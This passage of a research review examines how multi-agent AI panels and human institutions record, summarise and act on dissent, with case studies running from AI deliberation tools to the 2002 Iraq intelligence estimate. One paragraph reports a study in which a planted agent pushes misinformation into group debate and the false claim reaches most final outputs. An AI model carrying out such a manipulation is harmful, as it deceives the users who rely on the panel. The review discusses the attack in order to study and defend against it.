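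A dissenting answer also deserves more weight if the dissenter has evidence that the others lack. Several of the hardest Colombian law questions depended on a document the models had not received or a court ruling issued after their training, and none of the models could search the web. If one agent out of 15 had been able to look up the ruling, its answer should have counted for more than the other 14 combined. A system can check whether a dissenter has such evidence by asking for its source.

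Dissent that comes from an agent's instructions is much weaker evidence. In *Minority Sentinel*, each debater had a role, and GPT-4o-mini was told to be a rigorous auditor who resists conformity. It was the lone dissenter in six of the nine cases where the classifier wrongly overturned the majority. An agent that holds its position because of its prompt can look much like one that holds it because it is right. Kaesberg and colleagues also asked agents to challenge the group's final answer if they disagreed with it. These challenges did not improve the answers overall and made them slightly worse on reasoning questions.

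A persistent dissenter can be malicious. *The Deliberative Illusion* gave one agent a piece of misinformation and an opposing position, and gave the other agents true but partial evidence. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had identified every such claim as false when it could read the full news story. Protecting minority answers without checking them would make this attack easier. A system should keep the dissenter's answer but check the evidence against the original documents before giving the answer extra weight.

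## AI systems that show users their disagreement

When AI agents still disagree after a debate, the user usually sees only one answer. A few systems show the disagreement instead. Their designers have mostly tested whether the output is accurate or whether people like it, and seldom whether seeing the disagreement helps people decide.

### Letting the user choose the jury

Websites use classifiers, models that sort items into categories, to find abusive comments. A developer usually pays several people to label each comment, then trains the classifier on the majority's label and discards the minority's. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 comments, each labelled by five people. The labellers disagreed with one another about whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time.

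Jury Learning predicts how each of 17,280 labellers would rate a new comment. The user, typically a developer or a moderator, specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, and returns the median jury's verdict. The user also sees how each juror voted and how many juries reached the opposite verdict.

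The user can then ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose jurors rate comments from 0 to 4, and a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1. If the men's predicted ratings average 0.6 and the women's average 2.0, a jury of nine men and three women gives an average of 0.95, so the verdict is "not toxic". Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.07 and reverses the verdict. A user who saw only "not toxic" would not know that changing one juror could reverse it.

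Gordon and colleagues checked the model's predictions against real labels held out from training. The average error for an individual labeller was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, and the improvement was especially large for Black labellers (from 1.12 to 0.65). They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to each compose a jury. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. However, the moderators did not use the system for actual moderation, so the study does not show whether seeing a split jury would have changed their decisions.

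A user can also pick jurors to get the verdict they already want. This may be legitimate when a community is setting its own standards, since the disagreement is partly about preferences, but on a question of fact it would only hide evidence.

### Group statements and minority critiques

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind also predicted individuals' reactions, but used the predictions to find one text that a whole group would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

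Each member of a group of about five writes a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members rank the most promising drafts and write private critiques of the winner. The system revises the statement in response, and the members vote again.

In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, who had some training and were promised a bonus. When members chose between the first winning statement and the revised one, about two-thirds chose the revision.

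The revisions also gave the minority more weight. The researchers used software to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how far the minority's opinions pulled the statement towards their side. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revision. For example, if the majority's opinions were at +1 and the minority's at −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28.

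However, a vague statement could have a value of 0.28 without including any of the minority's arguments. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the human mediators' did, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

Members' opinions also moved, more often towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority side in 20% to 26%. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Members wrote and voted in private, so they were under less pressure than an NIH panel drafting late at night. Tessler and colleagues also found no sign that groups moved further when more of the statements they read leaned towards the majority. Some members may simply have found the statements persuasive. But someone who reads only the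 final statement can't tell how many members changed their minds or still disagree.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto to protect minorities from the machine's majoritarian voting rule. The paper notes that under this rule, the influence minorities had on average across experiments is not guaranteed in any one case. If three of five members slightly prefer a statement that the other two find insulting, the rule can choose it. The strength of the proposed veto depends on the size of the minority. Two members out of five are 40% of the group, so they could block a statement if both preferred more than 60% of the possible alternatives to it. In simulations with ChatGPT-generated preferences, the machine's voting rule sometimes chose statements that did badly on this test.

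A veto lets a minority block statements it can't accept, but it doesn't add the minority's view to the text. For example, governments have a veto over the IPCC's summary, but its readers don't learn who disagreed.

Other critics want people to have more control over how a system represents them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from their work that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system has used their contributions. The Habermas Machine's developers now also suggest, in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), that an AI mediator could point out disagreements that the whole group recognises, so that a later vote or negotiation can focus on them. The online platform Polis already does something like this without writing a joint statement. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that Polis groups people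 by how they vote and shows where the groups differ.

### Agents with instructions to disagree

Two systems from 2026 keep disagreement in their output by instructing agents to disagree. In *EJAI*, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) present a tool for residents deciding what to think about a proposed data centre. It combines a map of local conditions, such as water stress, with 107 documents and 44 public comments. A resident can ask two personas a question, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive. Both receive the same evidence, and the second reads the first's answer before replying. The resident sees both answers with citations, followed by a table of the shared evidence, each persona's interpretation and the missing information.

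The researchers introduced two measures for these exchanges. Non-Collapse is the share of exchanges in which the personas interpreted the evidence in meaningfully different ways, and Rebuttal Grounding is the share in which the second persona gave a substantive reply to the first. GPT-4o scored the exchanges for the table below.

| Who answers | Parts of questions answered | Claims that the evidence supports | Non-Collapse |
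|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 27 of 27 | 83 of 84 | Not applicable |
| Advocate alone | 27 of 27 | 75 of 75 | Not applicable |
| Executive alone | 23 of 27 | 70 of 77 | Not applicable |
| Advocate, then Executive | 27 of 27 | 150 of 156 | 11 of 12 |
| Executive, then Advocate | 26 of 27 | 143 of 150 | 9 of 12 |

The stricter scorer, GPT-6 Astra, gave Non-Collapse 10 of 12 in both orders. The Executive alone left out evidence that conflicted with its priorities, and adding the Advocate restored most of it, which is a good reason to show both sides. But the Executive also made 14 of the 20 unsupported claims, such as that data centres use "recycled water for cooling". GPT-4o gave Rebuttal Grounding 12 of 12 in both orders, which shows that the second persona always replied to the first, not that its replies were true.

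Non-Collapse is hard to interpret because the personas are told to disagree, so a high score mainly shows that they follow instructions. If the evidence on some point were overwhelming, honest agents would converge, and the measure would count that as a failure. A resident also can't tell from the exchange whether informed people are evenly split on a question or divided 99 to 1.

Fifteen people prepared for an imaginary town hall meeting using EJAI, the map alone, and the map with an ordinary chatbot. In the transcripts, the researchers counted 21 instances of people checking information with EJAI, 12 with the chatbot and 5 with the map alone. However, people drew on local evidence, such as residents' testimony, less often with EJAI (47 instances, compared with 74 and 71). One participant ranked EJAI last because the personas seemed to have "their conclusions before their information". Another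 took agreement between the personas as a sign that a claim was credible, although both run on the same model and read the same documents.

With so few participants and several new features at once, the study can't show that the personas caused these differences. It also didn't test whether people made better decisions, because there was no correct recommendation to compare their answers with.

Liu (2026), in *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support*, describes Meta Council, a prototype that works more like an expert panel. The user submits a question and can add background documents. Several agents, usually five in Liu's tests, take on different professional personas and answer without seeing one another's work. Each gives a recommendation, a confidence score, the main considerations and risks, and any points on which a reasonable expert might disagree with it. A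 synthesiser then writes an advisory document with seven parts:

- an executive summary
- an analysis arranged by theme
- the points on which the agents agree
- dissenting views, with the name, weight and confidence of the agent behind each
- a table of risks
- a recommended action
- an overall confidence score

Most panels also include a safety officer whose views count double. If that agent fails to answer, the session stops.

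The attribution makes this look like a signed dissent, but the instructions to the agents blur the difference between a dissent and a caveat. An agent that recommends surgery but adds that some surgeons would wait has stated a caveat, while one that recommends waiting has dissented. Both can appear as "dissenting views", so a hurried reader could easily confuse them. How often agents raise dissenting points also depends heavily on the model. Nearly every agent did so when the panel ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, but fewer than one in five did on Claude Haiku 4.5.

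The overall confidence score seems to be of little use, because it averaged 0.50 in every test for which Liu reports it, whether the synthesis got 75% of the questions right or 50%. Liu also tried to measure how often the dissents were correct, but the result was close to zero everywhere, which Liu attributes to the difficulty of scoring free text against a multiple-choice answer. Nobody has yet asked human experts to judge the documents, so the tests provide little evidence about the feature that sets Meta Council apart.

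### Commercial products that compare models

In March 2026, Microsoft added a mode called Council to Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot assistant. The company's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), explains that one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report on the user's question. A separate judge model then writes a cover letter on where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each one adds. Microsoft's help page states that users keep both full reports, so anyone who reads both can find disagreements that the cover letter leaves out. With only two reports, there is no majority or minority, so the user has to compare their arguments.

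Researcher's default mode, Critique, instead gives the user a single report, which one model drafts and another reviews and improves. Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks from a benchmark, and it scored 7 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper. The announcement describes no test of either mode's effect on users' decisions. It also gives no scores for Council, perhaps partly because the benchmark grades the accuracy, depth, presentation and citations of one report, so it has no obvious way to reward a system for telling the user that two good reports conflict.

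The AI search company Perplexity has a similar feature, Model Council, which sends a question to three models. According to CIOL, a technology news site, a synthesiser resolves conflicts between the answers where possible, writes a single answer, and highlights where the models agree and disagree. The synthesiser therefore determines which conflicts are left for the user to consider.

### How a synthesiser loses a dissent

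In many of these designs, one model still writes the text that users are most likely to read. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models cover minority opinions when they summarise what a large group thinks. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, then asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinions and rate AI-written summaries. They used the ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a particular opinion, and then used it to score 18 language models.

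To study minority opinions, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All 18 models represented the people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and up to 0.08 on tariffs, which is about as large as the difference between the best and worst models.

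The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, with an average gap of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap was no more than 0.002 for randomly chosen opinions.

Few of the people who thought they were in the minority held unusual opinions. They often wrote hesitantly, even when their views were common. People who did hold unusual opinions, such as one who used AI to help ferment kombucha, often didn't realise it.

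It is hard to tell how much practical harm these gaps cause. The scoring model's ratings correlated only at about 0.48 with people's ratings, and it may fail to recognise unusual opinions even when a summary includes them. A summary of 1,000 opinions also doesn't need to mention every rare one. But a dissent on a panel of five matters much more to the reader than one opinion in a thousand, and a synthesiser can likewise neglect it because it is rare or hesitant.

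If four agents agree and one dissents, the synthesiser reads the majority's point four times and the objection once. Explicit weights can make this worse. One Meta Council setting weights agents by confidence. If four equally qualified agents are 70% confident and the dissenter is 90% confident, the dissenter gets 0.9 / (4 × 0.7 + 0.9), or 24% of the weight. The other four get 76% even if they are copies of one model making the same mistake.

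A synthesiser may also have instructions to reconcile conflicting findings, as in OpenAI's sample code. Even without such instructions, it may miss the same errors as the agents in the majority.

Arranging a document by theme can also obscure an objection, even if the synthesiser keeps every fact. Suppose one agent objects to buying a company because its largest contract ends in March, and without that contract it can't repay its loan. A thematic analysis might put the contract under "customers" and the loan under "finance". The reader would then see two ordinary risks and miss the link between them that makes the objection decisive.

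Liu's accuracy tests show how much a synthesiser can lose. In each row below, panels of five Qwen 2.5 7B agents answered 20 multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Most confident agent | Majority vote | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 10 right | 16 right | 15 right |
| Law | 15 right | 11 right | 10 right |
| Software engineering | 16 right | 15 right | 10 right |

Liu suggests that in law and software engineering, one agent often has the right rule and the synthesiser dilutes its answer with the others' wrong answers. This fits the law questions, where the most confident agent got four more right than the vote. It doesn't fully explain the software questions, where the vote got 15 right and the synthesis only 10. The synthesiser must have got at least five questions wrong that the vote got right, so it can lose a correct majority answer as well as a correct dissent.

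These are small samples from a small model, and synthesis does not always do worse than voting. When Liu repeated the mixed test with five different panels, synthesis averaged 79% and voting averaged 74%.

A designer can reduce the risk by giving users the dissenting agent's own text, as Microsoft's Council does with its full reports. But two complete research reports take a long time to read, and a user who stops after the cover letter will see only the disagreements the judge model included there.

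## Whether readers act on a recorded dissent

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that recorded dissents from three parts of the government. Ten days later, Congress authorised war. The dissenters were right on the points they disputed, and their main objection was easy to find. A dissent can therefore be recorded and still have little visible effect on what readers do.

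### The dissents in the Iraq estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the US intelligence agencies' joint view of a question, and an agency that still disagrees can add its own. Senators asked for the Iraq estimate in September 2002, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual months. It ran to about 90 pages and began with a short summary called the key judgments.

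Most of the agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research saw no "compelling case" for a revived programme and thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, also dissented on the tubes because it doubted that they were for centrifuges. But it concurred, based on other evidence, that the programme had restarted.

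The table compares the declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), with the version the CIA released to the public on 4 October 2002.

| Dissent | Classified summary | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| State Department bureau, on the nuclear programme | A pointer in the first paragraph and two full paragraphs near the end | Missing, apart from the phrase "most analysts" |
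| Energy Department, on the tubes | A sentence in brackets straight after the majority's claim | "Some" specialists disagree, with no agency named |
| Air Force intelligence, on whether Iraq's drones were mainly for chemical and biological weapons | A separate note on the drones | Missing, apart from the phrase "most analysts" |

The State Department bureau had another objection that was much harder to find. Pages 24 and 25 of the full estimate reported that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The bureau called such claims "highly dubious" on page 84, at the end of an annex about aluminium tubes.

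The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) records how officials explained the changes in the public version. They said the agencies don't reveal their disagreements in public documents, because Iraq could have learned that rockets made a believable cover story. This is a weak reason for leaving out the Energy Department's name, since the public version mentioned the conventional-weapons explanation anyway. An official had also told the drafters to avoid the word "we", because nobody had decided whose name would be on the paper. Removing phrases such as "we judge" turned several assessments into statements of fact. The committee concluded that the public version misrepresented what the agencies thought.

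Even the classified phrase "most agencies" was misleading about the tubes. Only four of the agencies analysed every type of intelligence, and they split evenly, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency against the Energy Department and the State Department bureau. The majority depended on two agencies that mainly collect intelligence, one from intercepted communications and the other from images.

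The four analytic agencies split 3 to 1 on the nuclear programme as a whole, but the three in the majority did not all have the same reasons. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency relied on the tubes. The Energy Department relied on other evidence, including the reports about African uranium, which the other agencies gave little weight. As with the judges in the contract case, the majority agreed on little beyond the conclusion, and the vote count did not show this.

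The Senate committee noted that the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the main experts on the disputed points. But *Case Study*, a chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, adds that the Army's specialists in conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Their opinion made the CIA more confident. So each group of specialists thought the tubes were badly suited to the use it knew best. Anyone who saw both opinions would have had good reason not to treat the tubes as strong evidence of anything.

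### Who read the dissents, and what they did

In The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the whole estimate before the vote, and the offices of another 38 said they had not or could not recall. The true number of readers may be lower, since The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators read past the summary. Senators who read only the summary would have seen the bureau's main dissent but not its objection on page 84.

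National Journal's *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (2006) reports that President George W. Bush received a separate summary that mentioned the Energy and State departments' dissents on the tubes. The CIA also told senior officials about the disagreement, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". That claim made it almost impossible to prove the dissent right, because any sign that the tubes were for rockets could count as evidence of deception.

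After the invasion, officials explained why the dissents had had so little influence. In the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003), Rice, the national security adviser, described the bureau's objection on uranium as a standard footnote, 59 pages away from the bulk of the estimate. She said neither she nor the president had known of any concern about the underlying intelligence. A week later, an unnamed official discussed the bureau's dissent on the nuclear programme in the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). The official noted that the bureau was only "one of six agencies" and that the United States had badly underestimated Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

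The point about 1991 was a serious reason to discount the dissent. It would still count as uptake if an official understood the bureau's argument but decided that underestimating Iraq a second time would be the worse mistake. Where the footnote appeared in the document has no bearing on whether Iraq was buying uranium, and a count of agencies is weak evidence when the specialists are evenly split.

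National Journal reports that several senior officials, including Vice President Dick Cheney, publicly cited the tubes without disclosing the split. Secretary of State Colin Powell did mention the disagreement when he spoke to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Some later documents also omitted the bureau's dissent. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* cites the example of a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration.

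Investigators found after the war that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since 1991, and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. But the classified summary also stated, wrongly and without dissent, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A senator could have accepted the bureau's entire dissent on the nuclear programme and still voted for war because of those weapons, so the vote doesn't prove that readers ignored the dissent.

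Some disagreement also went unrecorded. One of the bureau's analysts told the Senate committee that he disagreed with the majority about the drones but had not joined the Air Force's note, probably because of the rush.

At least one later estimate was more open about dissent. The public summary of the November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme stated that the Energy Department was less confident than other agencies that Iran had halted the entire programme. It also gave the State Department bureau's more cautious view of when Iran could produce enough uranium for a weapon. Both notes came directly after the claims they qualified, so readers would have found them hard to miss.

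### Three effects of showing a dissent

We can't know from history what Congress would have done if the public version had named the dissenting agencies. Experiments can compare readers who see a disagreement with readers who don't, but they differ in whether they measure the effect on readers' trust in the panel, how closely readers follow its advice, or how good their decisions are. A patient who learns that one of five doctors opposes an operation may trust the clinic more for disclosing this, but become less willing to have the operation and be worse off as a result.

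*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014), which Dang cites, comes closest to measuring whether people follow advice. In this survey experiment, scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy.

Later work on climate change found a weaker link between what people think scientists believe and what they want governments to do. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but it raised their own belief in climate change by no more than about 0.1 and did not directly increase support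 for public action.

That message gave people a percentage but not the minority's reasons. Readers may respond differently to a dissent that gives reasons they can check against the evidence, such as the minority report on mammograms.

Studies of the US Supreme Court mostly measure whether people accept a ruling. In *Courting the Public* (2009), Zink, Spriggs and Scott found that people were more willing to agree with and accept a decision when the justices were unanimous. But in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014), Salamone found that on prominent issues, a dissent could make opponents of a ruling more willing to accept it, apparently because it suggested that the court had given their side a fair hearing. A dissent may therefore make a ruling look less certain and the process look fairer, but neither effect shows whether the ruling was correct.

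### Second opinions on AI advice

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on how second opinions affect people making decisions with a recommendation from an AI model. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, people followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected correct ones more often, whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. People who could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion sometimes avoided wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the correct ones.

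Relying less on AI can lead to better or worse decisions. Suppose a panel of AI agents splits over two possible answers, one of which is right, and recommends the majority's answer. A reader who sees only the recommendation follows it 95% of the time when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. If the reader also sees the dissent, these figures fall to 80% and 60%.

The reader loses 15 percentage points of accuracy when the panel is right and gains 30 when it is wrong. If the panel is right with probability *p*, the overall change in accuracy is:

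0.30(1 − p) − 0.15p = 0.30 − 0.45p

Showing the dissent raises this reader's accuracy only if *p*, the probability that the majority is right, is below two-thirds. In the three-agent debates of *Minority Sentinel*, the majority was right in about 74.5% of all 2 to 1 splits, but in only about 53% of those on common-sense questions. Showing the dissent would therefore lower this reader's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points overall, but raise it by about 6 points on the common-sense questions. The reader would follow the panel less often in both cases, so an experiment that measured only reliance would not show whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

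The reader in this example does better than someone who discounts all advice equally, but still rejects too many correct answers. Unlike a bare vote count, a dissent that cites a document or identifies a faulty step gives the reader something to check. That could help the reader reject wrong recommendations while rejecting fewer correct ones.

### Losers' consent

People on the losing side of a vote may accept the result as legitimate while still disagreeing with it. Political scientists call this losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing other people's views and experiences makes such consent more likely. The study asked 181 online workers in the United States to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour.

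About half the participants then explored a chart that placed other people according to their predicted support for the proposal. They had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high support. Each profile contained a short biography and recorded excerpts from an interview conducted by an AI. All participants then learned that the decision had gone against their vote. The researchers had arranged this because people examine a process most closely when they lose.

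| Outcome | Effect of seeing the chart, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | +0.34 |
| Support for the policy | +0.10, no clear effect |

If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.71 standard deviations moves an average person above about three-quarters of the comparison group. The evidence on willingness to abide by the decision was weaker (*p* = 0.06). The chart raised trust but hardly changed participants' support for the policies.

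About half the participants had given a 45-minute interview to the AI interviewer a week earlier. For them, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had put more into the process and were more upset by losing. The interview did make people feel more heard.

People who didn't see the chart learned almost nothing about the other voters, so any explanation might have raised their trust. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing opposing views from the effect of hearing real voices. One participant who had seen the chart remarked, "That's not a reason", and wanted a better justification than majority support.

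The larger problem is that participants trusted a result the researchers had fixed. The researchers had selected the profiles so that average support on the chart matched the announced decision. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but concluded that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. A display of disagreement can thus increase trust in a decision that does not reflect the votes. Designers who judge a dissent format only by how much users trust it could choose one that makes bad decisions easier to accept.

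### Authentic and assigned dissent

The effect of a dissent may also depend on whether anyone believes it. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who held a minority view with people assigned to argue for one. Groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better ideas. In a related 2001 study, an assigned opponent tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held. People who know the dissenter is playing a role may see the objection as something to answer rather than a sign that they could be wrong.

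Assigned dissent can still be better than none. In an experiment that Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published in 1986, groups that used a devil's advocate made better business recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision, so the method that produced worse recommendations would have looked better if judged by satisfaction alone.

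A genuine dissenter can help a group even when wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and they had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different favourites succeeded significantly more often, even if nobody's first choice was correct. Disagreement seems to have given them a reason to keep comparing information. An official who reads the report afterwards doesn't get this benefit, because the discussion is already over.

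Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could help a junior member disagree with senior colleagues. They divided 96 people in South Korea into groups of three seniors and one junior. The groups had to choose whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The junior also believed the seniors' evaluation would affect his or her pay, although everyone was paid the same.

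Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI agent regularly posted its own arguments against the majority. In the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these messages, so they couldn't tell when the AI was repeating the junior's view. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

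| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI argues against the majority | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors liked having an AI that disagreed with the seniors. One said it meant they were not the only person who stood out. But when the AI relayed their own objections, they felt less safe and less satisfied than with no AI. The seniors often dismissed what it posted, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior then saw the argument dismissed by colleagues who did not know that someone in the group believed it.

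The relay protected the junior's identity by making a real dissent look like an assigned one, but this also gave the seniors an excuse to ignore it. An anonymous note from "a member of the group" might have worked better, though in a group of four the others could have guessed who wrote it. Agents on an AI panel don't need anonymity, so the panel's report can state whether a dissenting agent reached its answer independently or was told to disagree.

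Only 12 juniors used each version of the system, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The juniors' opinions also came partly from the researchers' instructions, so the relayed views were less authentic than a real employee's. The AI's arguments seem to have improved the juniors' experience more than their influence, because the groups' final decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues couldn't judge whether those decisions were good, because neither task had a correct answer.

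## A format for reporting dissent from an AI panel, with a worked example

NASA, the US space agency, is unusual in requiring people who disregard a dissent to explain why. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* describes how the two sides of a technical dispute set out the facts they agree on, their differing positions and reasons, and the likely effects. A more senior manager then decides. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the dissenter receives a record of the decision and can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

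The table compares NASA's process with the other ways of recording disagreement. A dash means the body publishes no or almost no individual dissents.

| Body | Who may dissent | Signed? | Reasons required? | Where readers find it | Who must answer | Cost to the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Any judge on the case | Yes | No, but usual | With the ruling | Nobody, though the majority often does | Writing time and colleagues' goodwill |
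| EU Court of Justice | Nobody | – | – | – | – | – |
| European Court of Human Rights | Any judge on the case | Yes | No, but usual | With the judgment | Nobody | Writing time and, until 2010, perhaps reappointment |
| German Constitutional Court | Any judge in a senate | Yes | Yes | With the decision | Nobody | Writing an opinion within three weeks |
| IPCC summary | Government delegates | – | – | – | – | – |
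| International AI Safety Report | Advisory panel members | Yes | No | Footnote or appendix | Nobody | Writing a short note |
| UN AI panel | No procedure yet | – | – | – | – | – |
| NIH panels | Any member | Yes | No, but usual | With the panel's statement | Nobody | Extra writing at the end of a long meeting |
| FDA committees | Every voting member | Yes | Members give them aloud | Transcript | Nobody | Almost nothing |
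| European Medicines Agency | Any committee member | Yes | Yes | End of the assessment report | Nobody | Writing an argument |
| 2002 Iraq estimate | Any agency | By agency | No, but usual | Beside the claim, or 60 pages away | Nobody | Staff time in a three-week rush |
| NASA | Anyone with a serious technical concern | Yes | Yes | Project record | A more senior manager | Preparing a case, and perhaps appeals |

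### Where the comparison with AI fails

If Epstein and colleagues are right, judges dissent only when it seems worth the effort, so a published dissent is a sign that its author cared about the point. An AI agent can write a dissent in seconds, so readers learn little from the fact that it dissented. The system therefore needs another way to separate serious objections from trivial ones.

Agents also have no reputation to lose. A judge who keeps signing weak dissents loses colleagues' respect, but an agent doesn't, so its signature is no guarantee of care. The agents that Mansuri and colleagues tested still held back under pressure to agree, even though they had no reputation to protect.

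The biggest difference is that anyone can copy an agent. If a developer runs the dissenting agent five more times, a 4 to 1 vote against its view can become a 6 to 4 vote in favor, without any new information. Copies can also inflate a majority, and even different models can provide overlapping information. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that checked software packages provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. A report should therefore name the model behind each vote.

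A developer can check whether a dissent is stable by running fresh copies of the agent that dissented. If the dissent disappears, it may have been due to chance. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, took 15 verdicts from close votes and had the same AI judge decide each one five times. In three of the 15, at least one answer differed from the others. A developer can also run the panel on old questions to build a record for each dissenter.

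### Six parts of the report

The format below is a proposal, and nobody has tested its six parts together. Some of them have evidence behind them individually.

| Part of the report | Human case behind it | Evidence for AI panels |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, saved before discussion | FDA members vote at the same time | Tested: independent drafts improve accuracy. Proposal: showing them to the user |
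| Votes on premises as well as the conclusion | The contract case with three judges | Partly tested: auditing the points where agents' reasoning diverges. Proposal: showing the votes |
| Strongest dissent beside the main finding | The 2007 Iran estimate | Partly tested: people have used advice from split panels. Proposal: the placement |
| Evidence that would settle the dispute | The SPRINT blood-pressure trial | Tested on computer code |
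| The dissenter's past accuracy | The Iraq estimate, where an official counted agencies instead | Partly tested: past debates help predict when a minority is right. Proposal: showing the figure |
| Written reply from the decision-maker | NASA | Proposal |

The system should save each agent's premises along with its first answer. A vote on the premises might reveal disagreements that the final vote hides, as in the doctrinal paradox or the internal traces of dissent in *Silent Dissent*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* merges duplicate reasoning before examining where the agents diverge, so that an argument doesn't gain weight through repetition.

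The dissent should appear in the dissenter's own words, so that its evidence doesn't disappear from the final text, as it did in some of the medical cases that Zhu and colleagues audited. If several agents dissent for different reasons, the strongest dissent is the one most dangerous to ignore, given both how likely it is to be right and how much harm would follow if it were right and ignored.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is the closest test of showing people a split panel. In the study, 348 people made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, before and after reading answers and explanations from one, three or five AI advisers. Depending on the task, people's final answers matched a unanimous panel of five in 94% to 99% of cases, and the majority of a 4 to 1 panel in 79% to 90%. The advice made people significantly more accurate after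 a 4 to 1 split but not after a 3 to 2 split.

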